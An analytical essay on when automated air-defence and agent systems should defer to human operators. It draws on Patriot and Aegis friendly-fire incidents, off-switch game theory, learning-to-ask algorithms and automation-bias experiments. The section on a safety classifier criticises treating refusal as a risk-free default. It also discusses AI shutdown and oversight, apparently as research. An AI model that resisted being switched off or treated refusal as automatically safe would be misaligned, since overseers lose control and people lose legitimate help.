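On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the area did not fire at the missile. The General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, explained why in a 1992 report.

To follow a target, the Patriot's software predicts where it will be at the radar's next look and searches a small zone around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on precise timing. The system counted time in tenths of a second, but a tenth has no exact binary form, and the software cut it off after 24 bits. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, which is 3.6 million ticks:

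3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The auditors calculated that the range gate was off by 687 metres. The radar had detected the Scud on its first, wider search, but its next search covered the wrong area and found nothing, so the software dropped the detection as false.

The Dhahran crew had no time to decide whether to fire, because no target appeared on their screens. Neither requiring a person to approve each shot nor fully automating the system would have changed the outcome. The Stark's crew also wrongly held fire without anyone deciding to, but they had the threat on their screens.

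The Army already knew about the drift. Israeli users had reported it two weeks earlier, and on 21 February the Patriot project office warned units about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. According to the auditors, about 20 hours was enough for the system to lose a target. Restarting it would have reset the clock but left the battery blind for about a minute. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

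### The Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also criticised the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles, which were broad enough to cover many types found around the world, and the crew's training, which had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew relied on a neighbouring unit for contact with headquarters. The board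 judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if a real missile had been coming, waiting could have killed the crew.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. By his account, no person made a separate decision to shoot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt.

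In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also criticised the electronic identification system and the poor links between air-defence units. The task force wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. Later research on Patriot operators examined how far crews trust the system, and why.

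There is little reason to think that the repair made after Dhahran in 1991 caused the shootdowns of 2003. It corrected a clock error, which does not make a battery readier to fire. The deaths at Dhahran may have made the Army keener on fast, automatic missile defence, but neither the auditors nor the British board established that. The remedy of 2003 is more likely to cause harm in the other direction, by delaying fire against a real missile. The task force accepted that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation, and an operator who takes 20 seconds to check a track has used a third of the minute available to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

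### Gettysburg and the 2026 Iran war

A modern Aegis crew made the same error. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew had mistaken the jet, which was fitted out to refuel other aircraft, for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group attacking shipping there. Janes notes that the carrier group had been in the Red Sea for about a week and had just carried out its first strike on the Houthis. Both airmen ejected and survived.

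The cruiser fired a second missile at another Super Hornet, which escaped. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Investigators found that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser did not challenge the decision firmly enough.

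The Navy relieved the Gettysburg captain in January 2025 and later judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Crowe, by contrast, had found that Rogers acted reasonably on what he was told. On both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, 36 years apart, an officer approved the attack because of inaccurate information in the combat centre.

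In the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and that it was still investigating the cause (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). By September the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). This is good evidence that the engagement was a mistake, but it does not show whether a machine or a person misidentified the jets.

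A US F-16 was lost near Iran on 4 December. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reported that another American fighter was thought to have shot it down, so the loss does not count as an error by air defences.

First accounts of such events deserve caution. Crowe initially said that Flight 655 was outside its corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, and all the claims were wrong.

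### What the cases leave open

These cases are known because they ended badly. Nobody formally investigates when a crew correctly lets an airliner pass, so the cases cannot show how often crews or machines err, or which error is more common. In the month before the Vincennes incident, ships issued 150 challenges without shooting down an airliner. The Defense Science Board's task force counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection in 2003. The batteries engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Judging the Patriot's automation requires weighing these interceptions against the three airmen it killed, and also knowing how many friendly aircraft flew past the batteries unharmed.

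The cases are also poor evidence about what an autonomous weapon would have done. Officers made the final decision aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, and a human crew decided to shoot down the Tornado. An agent acting on the Vincennes's Aegis data in 1988 would have had the right altitude, but Aegis could not tell an Airbus from an F-14, and the aircraft was still flying towards the ship without answering its warnings. Whether the agent would have fired depends on the threshold someone had set for it beforehand.

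## When asking a human lowers the risk

A system that compares its score with a preset threshold can either fire or hold fire, and deferral adds the option of asking a human. In the running example, the contact is 60 percent likely to be an attacker, and the loss is 100 for a wrong engagement and 40 for a wrong hold, so the expected loss is 40 for firing and 24 for holding. An officer who knows more than the system can bring the expected loss below 24, but a wrong or late answer can raise it.

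### The off-switch game

The standard model of this choice comes from research on whether a machine would let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering a single action. It can act at once, which gives the human a utility U that the robot can only estimate. It can switch itself off, which gives the human 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, and the value of deferring is

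Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U. The first term is the expected utility if the human chooses. The second is the expected utility of the better option without asking, which is either acting or switching off.

A rational human stops an action whenever its value to them is negative and otherwise allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot therefore never expects to do worse by asking such a human than by deciding alone, and that it expects to do better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. If the human stops the robot, the action would have done harm, so the robot loses nothing by asking. They compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

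On the ship, switching off means holding fire. Compared with holding, firing gains 40 if the contact is an attacker and loses 100 if it is not, for an average of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 100 = −16, so the system should hold if it does not ask. An officer who always recognised the aircraft would fire only on attackers, for an average gain of 0.6 × 40 = 24. This gain is Δ, and it cancels the whole expected loss from holding fire.

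The zero for switching off looks like the harmless stop that combat lacks, but here it is only a reference point. In Carey and Everitt's theorem, zero marked a level of harm that shutdown must not exceed. In the off-switch game, only the difference between acting and being off matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the utility of being off vary with the situation, so that holding fire can be worth −40 against a bomber and 0 against an airliner. A human who knows the situation picks the better outcome each time, and

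E[max(u_act, u_off)] ≥ max(E[u_act], E[u_off])

holds however bad being off is. Deferring to such a person is still at least as good as either fixed choice. This is a modest guarantee, since if both options kill people, the officer can only pick the one that kills fewer.

### What the officer knows

In the original game, the machine is unsure what the human wants, and the human knows exactly what the action is worth. On a warship, everyone agrees that the system should stop bombers and spare airliners, but nobody is sure which kind of aircraft is approaching. Garber and colleagues' version fits this situation better, because the human and the machine each see only part of what is happening. In their version, always deferring is optimal if the human has all the machine's relevant information, and the machine never needs to ask if it has all the human's.

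When an agent and a human each have information the other lacks, the best policy can be to ask only sometimes. In Garber and colleagues' example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of an operating system, and the user knows which version is running. Matching code earns 3 points on the old version and 5 on the new. Old code on the new version fails gracefully and loses 1 point, while new code on the old version crashes the computer and loses 5. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on the new version, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. The user answers as before, but old code now also runs on the old version, where the user would have refused it for fear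 of a crash. Similarly, an officer who cannot see what a ship's system has detected may refuse a shot that the detections justify.

Garber and colleagues also show that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. On the Vincennes, Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude, but that information did not reach Captain Rogers in time, so the result that favours always asking the human did not apply.

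Human error can make deferring worse than not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone, in which a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They then model a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 20, an officer would approve firing at the airliner less than 1 percent of the time, and would wrongly hold fire against the bomber about 12 percent of the time. The model suits someone who knows what is at stake and is careless about small things. It suits the Vincennes poorly, since that crew made their error on the decision that mattered most because they were mistaken about the aircraft. An error rate that stays the same whatever the stakes is cruder but probably closer to such cases.

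In both versions of the game, the human always answers, and waiting for the answer doesn't affect the outcome. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the game's main results depend on human feedback carrying no penalty.

### Late answers and wrong answers

Let h be the chance that an officer who answers in time answers wrongly, whichever kind of aircraft it is. A wrong answer costs 40 if the contact is an attacker and 100 if it is not, which averages 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 64. Let q be the chance that the answer comes too late, in which case the system uses its fallback. If the fallback is to hold fire, the expected cost of asking is

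24q + 64(1 − q)h

Holding fire without asking carries a risk of 24. Asking lowers the risk when h is below 24/64 = 0.375, whatever q is, as long as some answers arrive in time. When an answer comes too late, the ship has held fire, as it would have done without asking, so delay reduces the benefit of asking but doesn't increase the risk.

If the system fires when nobody answers, the expected cost is

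40q + 64(1 − q)h

With an officer who is wrong one time in ten (h = 0.1), the two fallbacks give these costs:

| Chance of a late answer (q) | Hold if unanswered | Fire if unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 11.7 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.2 | 23.2 |
| 0.9 | 22.2 | 36.6 |

If more than about 52 percent of answers come late, asking a human and firing when none arrives in time is worse than holding fire without asking. When the fallback is the wrong choice for the contact, having a good officer does not make up for it.

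Holding fire is sometimes the worse fallback. For a contact that is 90 percent likely to be an attacker, the expected loss is 10 from firing and 36 from holding. With the same officer, a system that asks and holds fire in the meantime has an expected loss of 36q + 4.6(1 − q), where q is the probability that the answer comes late. This exceeds 10 when q is above 0.17, so the ship is safer with a system that fires without asking if more than about one answer in six comes late. A rule that requires an officer's approval for every shot can therefore cause deaths even when the officers are good.

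If the fallback is instead whichever of firing and holding has the lower expected harm, an officer with a 10 percent error rate reduces that harm for any contact scored between about 0.22 and 0.96. Below that range the system should hold fire without asking, and above it the system should fire without asking. The officer helps most at 0.71, where firing and holding have the same expected harm and anyone who is right more than half the time improves the result. At 0.99, the officer has to be wrong less than 2.5 percent of the time to improve it.

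These limits, like the firing threshold, depend on accurate scores. If only 60 percent of the contacts that the system scores at 0.99 are attackers, it will fire without asking, and the true expected loss will be 40. Asking an officer who answered in time would have reduced that to 6.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an agent that is overconfident in its estimates will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

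The formula also assumes that the officer has some evidence besides the system's score. An officer with automation bias, who approves whatever the system recommends, will hold fire at a score of 0.6, and the expected loss goes back to 24.

### How much time is left for a person

The chance that a human answers too late depends on how much time is available. In an illustrative case, a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, and detection and interception together take 35 seconds.

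| Missile speed | Time to arrival | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 83 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 28 seconds | none |

If officers answer within 48 seconds nine times in ten, then q, the probability that no answer arrives in time, is 0.1 for the slower missile. For the faster missile q is 1, so asking only delays the fallback.

Even an automatic interception would be 7 seconds too slow to stop the faster missile, so removing the officer would not save the ship. The radar would have to detect the missile at 31.5 kilometres to leave enough time for an automatic interception, and at 49.5 kilometres to also give an officer 20 seconds. Each extra kilometre of warning adds 3.3 seconds against the slower missile and 1.1 against the faster. A better-placed radar may therefore do more for human control than a rule requiring approval, because the rule does not give the officer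 more time.

An officer has less time to decide on each missile when there are several. If each decision takes 12 seconds, the officer can decide on four missiles in 48 seconds, and the system has to use its fallback for a fifth.

Telling officers to hurry lowers the rate of late answers (q) but probably raises the rate of wrong ones (h). Suppose a quick look produces wrong answers 30 percent of the time and late ones 5 percent of the time, while a careful check produces 10 percent wrong and 40 percent late. With the original contact and a system that holds fire when no answer arrives in time, the expected loss is 19.4 for the quick look and 13.4 for the careful check, so the careful check is better here.

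A system can also ask before it needs the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which studies office-style tasks where several agents share one person's attention, models a question as pending until the person answers or the agent finds the missing information and withdraws the question. The agent keeps working in the meantime. On the ship, the system could ask as soon as it detects the aircraft, keep calling it on the radio, and cancel the question if the pilot replies. This helps when the aircraft is 80 seconds away, but much less when the radar detects the threat late.

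*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), a position paper in favour of keeping people in agent systems, accepts that waiting for a human may not suit some time-critical uses. It proposes letting agents do most subtasks alone and involving people only at critical decision points. Those decisions can wait a few minutes in many kinds of office work, but in air defence the critical decision is usually also the most urgent one.

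### Algorithms that decide when to ask

The calculations above take p, q and h as given. A learning agent has to work out which questions are worth asking, and researchers have proved guarantees for some agents that do this.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that maintains many models of how the world might work, each with a probability. The agent takes the most probable models until together they cover a set share of the probability, such as 95 percent. It then rates each plan by its worst expected reward among those models. To decide whether to ask its human mentor, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and estimates the reward the mentor would get. If that estimate exceeds the rating of the agent's best plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses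 the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan is rated zero, the lowest possible reward.

Over time, this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. If it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even one its designers could not have described in advance. The proof relies on a model in which all reward ends once the event occurs. As long as the agent still considers that model, any plan that leads to the event scores zero.

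In combat, every plan may score zero, because firing could destroy an airliner and holding fire could sink the ship. The agent then hands the decision to its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter assume the mentor can act at any step. If the mentor's choice leads to disaster, the theorem still holds, because it covers only events that the agent's own actions cause. On the ship, if an airliner were ever shot down, the guarantee would make it likely that an officer rather than the system shot down the first one. That may matter for responsibility, but it does not protect the passengers. In its general form, the agent also needs far too much computation to build, and the results on performance and asking apply only in the long run, with no limit on how many engagements that takes.

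*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each decision a probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all its decisions. The paper lists autonomous weapons with a human operator as one possible use.

The first result is that an agent that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually if there is no limit on how complicated the mentor's judgement can be. This holds even if the mentor would always have avoided the catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, so that an answer about one section gives no information about the right action in another. The agent has to guess in every section it never asked about, and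 enough wrong guesses lead to catastrophe.

The positive result requires the mentor's decision rule to belong to a known and fairly simple family. The agent predicts the mentor's choice from past answers and sometimes asks at random to correct these predictions. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The rate of asking and the agent's extra risk over the mentor's then both fall towards zero.

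Learning from a human's answers lowers the risk only if an action that was safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. An airliner and a bomber on the same course can look almost identical on radar and need opposite responses. If the officer tells them apart with information the system never receives, the officer's last answer is a poor guide to the next contact. The system may not ask about the bomber at all, because it looks like something the system has already seen.

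Plaut and colleagues also want a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. An officer who is right nine times in ten has only a 35 percent chance of making ten decisions without an error. An army can follow the advice by not sending out an attack drone, but the crew of a ship under missile attack must still decide how to respond, and leaving out the agent would only give them less help.

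Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to agents that also have to do useful work. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It assumes that the agent observes its situation fully and can measure exactly how familiar that situation is, and they acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available. The agent could also need to ask a very large number of questions. Their upper bound grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers describe each situation. For a million decisions and ten numbers, that is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constants. The rate of asking falls towards zero, but too slowly for a crew to benefit.

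Practical systems have weaker guarantees and better measurements. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to check each action that another software agent proposes and to choose between executing it, asking the user and refusing. If refusing has the highest probability, the model refuses. Otherwise it computes

P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if the result reaches a threshold τ. With probabilities of 0.5 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing, the ratio is 0.625. At τ = 0.68 the model asks, and at τ = 0.5 it executes. Operators can therefore make it ask more or less often without retraining it.

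On 1,436 test cases, SAFETY SENTRY's choice matched the label 91.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for the best general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues tested. Two language models assigned the labels, and the researchers checked them. SAFETY SENTRY asked in 5.05 percent of the cases where it should have executed, and executed in 4.96 percent of those where it should have asked. On an email service left out of the training data, accuracy fell to 85.35 percent and needless questions rose to 16.5 percent. The check takes 1.57 seconds per action, during which the faster missile in the example travels 1.4 kilometres.

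Chen and colleagues trained and tested the model only on enterprise and office tasks. Its performance dropped on one unfamiliar email service, which suggests it would drop further in combat. A more basic problem is the refusal rule, which they call a safety floor and which the threshold cannot override. Refusing to delete a file usually changes nothing, but refusing to fire at a bomber lets it attack. SAFETY SENTRY therefore still treats refusal as a risk-free default, even though it has three options. Its error rates also don't account for how long the user takes to reply. A cyber-defence agent would face both problems, because an intruder can keep copying files both while the agent waits for permission to disconnect a server and after a refusal.

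### Costs the formula leaves out

The deferral formula counts only the harm from the final decision. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* accounts separately for notifying a person, the person's effort in answering and the wait. With h = 0.1 and a system that holds fire when it gets no answer, asking reduces harm by 12.3 when 30 percent of answers are late but by only 1.8 when 90 percent are. If each question carries a small fixed penalty of 2, asking is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. The earlier claim that asking helps for any value of q therefore holds only when questions carry no penalty.

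A ship takes on almost no risk by consulting an officer who sits beside the console. A drone hiding near enemy lines has to transmit to ask, and the enemy may locate it from the signal. The operator's reply can also reveal the operator's position. The risk added by asking might then exceed 12, in which case the drone should use its fallback even if a good officer is available. Jamming also raises q, so the drone may take on the full risk of transmitting and get no answer.

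Each question also leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate and found that, beyond a certain rate of requests, the number of dangerous actions that got through increased. Turan assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it in real people. An enemy can use cheap decoys to generate such requests. If the system decides separately whether to ask about each contact, it will ask too often in a mass attack because it doesn't account for the delay and errors that each question adds to later ones.

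## How people decide when the machine asks them

In the ship example, asking an officer lowers the risk only if the officer answers wrongly less than 37.5 percent of the time. The officer's error rate depends on training, workload, the information on the screen, and whether the screen already shows a recommendation. Researchers have measured the effect of a recommendation in experiments, mostly on civilians, while evidence about real crews comes largely from accidents.

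### Experiments on machine advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

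| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed in half the trials, and people almost never changed their answers when it agreed. The error rate across all trials therefore rose from 28 to about 37 percent in the laboratory, and from 35 to about 47 percent online. By the standard of the ship example, the online group was just accurate enough to be worth asking before it heard the advice, but not afterward.

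Participants deferred to the robot more often when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. A scripted introduction had warned all participants that the robot could make mistakes. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers 68 percent of the time with a humanoid robot and 65 percent of the time with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

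Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting and that they tested no soldiers. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. The experiments are good evidence that unsure people defer to a machine they know little about, but the error rates shouldn't be applied to a warship's crew.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with a task closer to the ship's problem. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

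People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. But their measure includes changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so a lower figure is not necessarily better. Participants had also averaged 53 percent correct in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

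The best military evidence so far comes from a repeat of this experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences. The cadets were volunteers earning course credit, not soldiers in combat, and the civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

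Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the opposite error of rejecting a machine's correct advice. They report it in about 45 percent of the easier AI trials in both groups. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer. Their historical example is also doubtful. They write that the Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system, but Aegis could not tell an Airbus from an F-14.

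All three studies tested whether people act on bad advice. Automation bias can also make people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm, which on a ship would lead to a wrong decision to hold. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure this failure to act.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a problem for systems that refer uncertain cases to people. Suppose a system classifies 990 of 1,000 tracks correctly and refers the 20 least certain ones to an officer. If 8 of its 10 errors are among those 20, it is right 99 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time on the tracks it refers. An officer who has learned to trust it on the other 980 tracks will trust it too much on these 20.

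### Patriot crews and lost practice

Two shootdowns in 2003 prompted the general in charge of the US Army's air-defence school to ask, in 2004, how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley recalls that the shootdowns did not surprise him.

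The Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing else flies and commanders would accept great risks. The Patriot works lower, among airliners and friendly jets. The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Scuds. The mode was nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

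Hawley's inquiry concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. Crews who watch software classify tracks lose the constant practice they would get from doing it by hand. They may go months without making a hard identification, then have to make one in a minute. This is a problem even when nobody trusts the machine too much, because an officer may suspect that the software is wrong but no longer be skilled enough to identify the track correctly.

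Hawley describes crews who never properly learned to supervise automation, not crews who lost the skill. His account is that of a single insider who had predicted trouble, but he put the warning in writing in 1992, in a draft of what became Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), so it was not hindsight. The gap he described may not have closed. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, who include Army researchers, write that the skill of supervising automation remains largely unaddressed in air and missile defence, and that most of the relevant research is about designing equipment.

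### Too many decisions, or one that arrives late

Even an officer who is in practice and properly sceptical can miss a machine's mistake when overloaded. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who supervises armed drones and receives a rapid series of targets, one of them a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. The pilot might well spot the mistake if that aircraft were the only target, but could miss it in the rush.

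The experiments give this some support. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often. The difference is small, and it may not be due to hurry alone, because those rounds had a shorter time limit and the aircraft was also more hidden.

Targeting software can also increase each person's load by reducing the staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed comparably to a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. If the output is the same, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as much.

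Late entry is a different problem that can arise even with a single target. The system may have followed an aircraft for two minutes before it asks for a decision, and the officer then has to catch up on the aircraft's course, the warnings already sent and the state of the ship's weapons. A 2026 paper by ARI, a Washington policy group, draws on a laboratory study of drivers taking over from an automated car. By the paper's interpretation, people given less than about 3 seconds cannot build even a minimal picture of the situation, and they keep improving with more time, up to about 7 seconds. An officer probably needs longer, because a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, while a radar track doesn't show whether an aircraft is on a scheduled flight.

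### When approval becomes a formality

An approval is a formality if the result would be the same without it. This can happen even when the person is alert, well trained and unhurried, if they have no independent information or no real freedom to refuse. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist quoted in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, points out that the person who is supposed to oversee such a system comes to depend on the information it presents.

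*Who is controlling whom?* gives an example in which every option may kill people. A drone thought to be carrying a bomb is flying over a populated area towards a sports stadium. The defence system works out where bringing it down would do the least harm, and an operator confirms that site or chooses another. The operator can overrule the system, but has little basis for doing so if everything they know about the city comes from the system's own population data.

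*Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, examined air-defence systems and several disasters, including the loss of Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns. As ARI summarises it, decades of automation have made it normal for operators to approve what the machine produces. Disasters are a biased sample here too. A fairer test would measure how often reviewers reject recommendations, and whether they reject wrong ones more often than right ones. Armies seldom publish these figures.

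The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Gaza and rests on journalism. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts had to check each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post article, think the reports of seconds-long reviews are probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted.

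The only evidence about the allegation is thus the testimony of anonymous witnesses and the denial of the accused army. But longer reviews alone would not catch wrong names. Suppose commanders accept names that are 80 percent likely to be right. About 200 of every thousand names would then be wrong, and reviewers who had only the evidence the program used could not find them, whether they spent twenty seconds or twenty minutes on each name.

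### The imagined soldier and a real one

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare these weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, is unaffected by fear or anger and always acts as intended. No such soldier exists, he writes, because bias, negative emotions and physical limits distort human decisions, especially in combat. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. He would therefore replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", a term that suggests people would approve the weapon rather than each attack.

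Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, is close to Heller's description of a real soldier but disagrees with Heller's conclusion. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an August day in 2009 when his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

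Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction and changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, because it depends on intent and context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and in his view more data will not enable a machine to tell which.

His own case does little to support this argument, because it was his judgement that failed. All his sources agreed, and a machine given the same reports might also have fired. The example of the child is stronger, but it is an argument about what machines cannot do, which the incident does not test.

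Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where he considers the situation clear. Hawley, who has decades of experience with one such system, the Patriot, describes the airspace it operates in as cluttered and ambiguous. Mistaken shootdowns of airliners and friendly jets support Hawley's view.

Heller is right that machines shouldn't be measured against soldiers who never make mistakes. But he compares soldiers as they are now with machines as he expects them to become. To decide between him and Ramos, we would need to compare people, machines and the two together on the same contacts, with the same information. Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment is a crude version of this test. People who heard the random robot were right about 63 percent of the time, which was better than the robot's 50 percent but worse than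 the 72 percent for people alone.

### Training and displays

The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they do not prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but they had also chosen a military career and may have differed in other ways. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introductory course could do harm by moving people from the wary end of the range to the overconfident middle. Their data compare different people at one time, so nobody has shown that an individual follows the curve while learning. Training can also teach the wrong thing. In Hawley's view, both Patriot crews in 2003 did what the Army had trained them to do.

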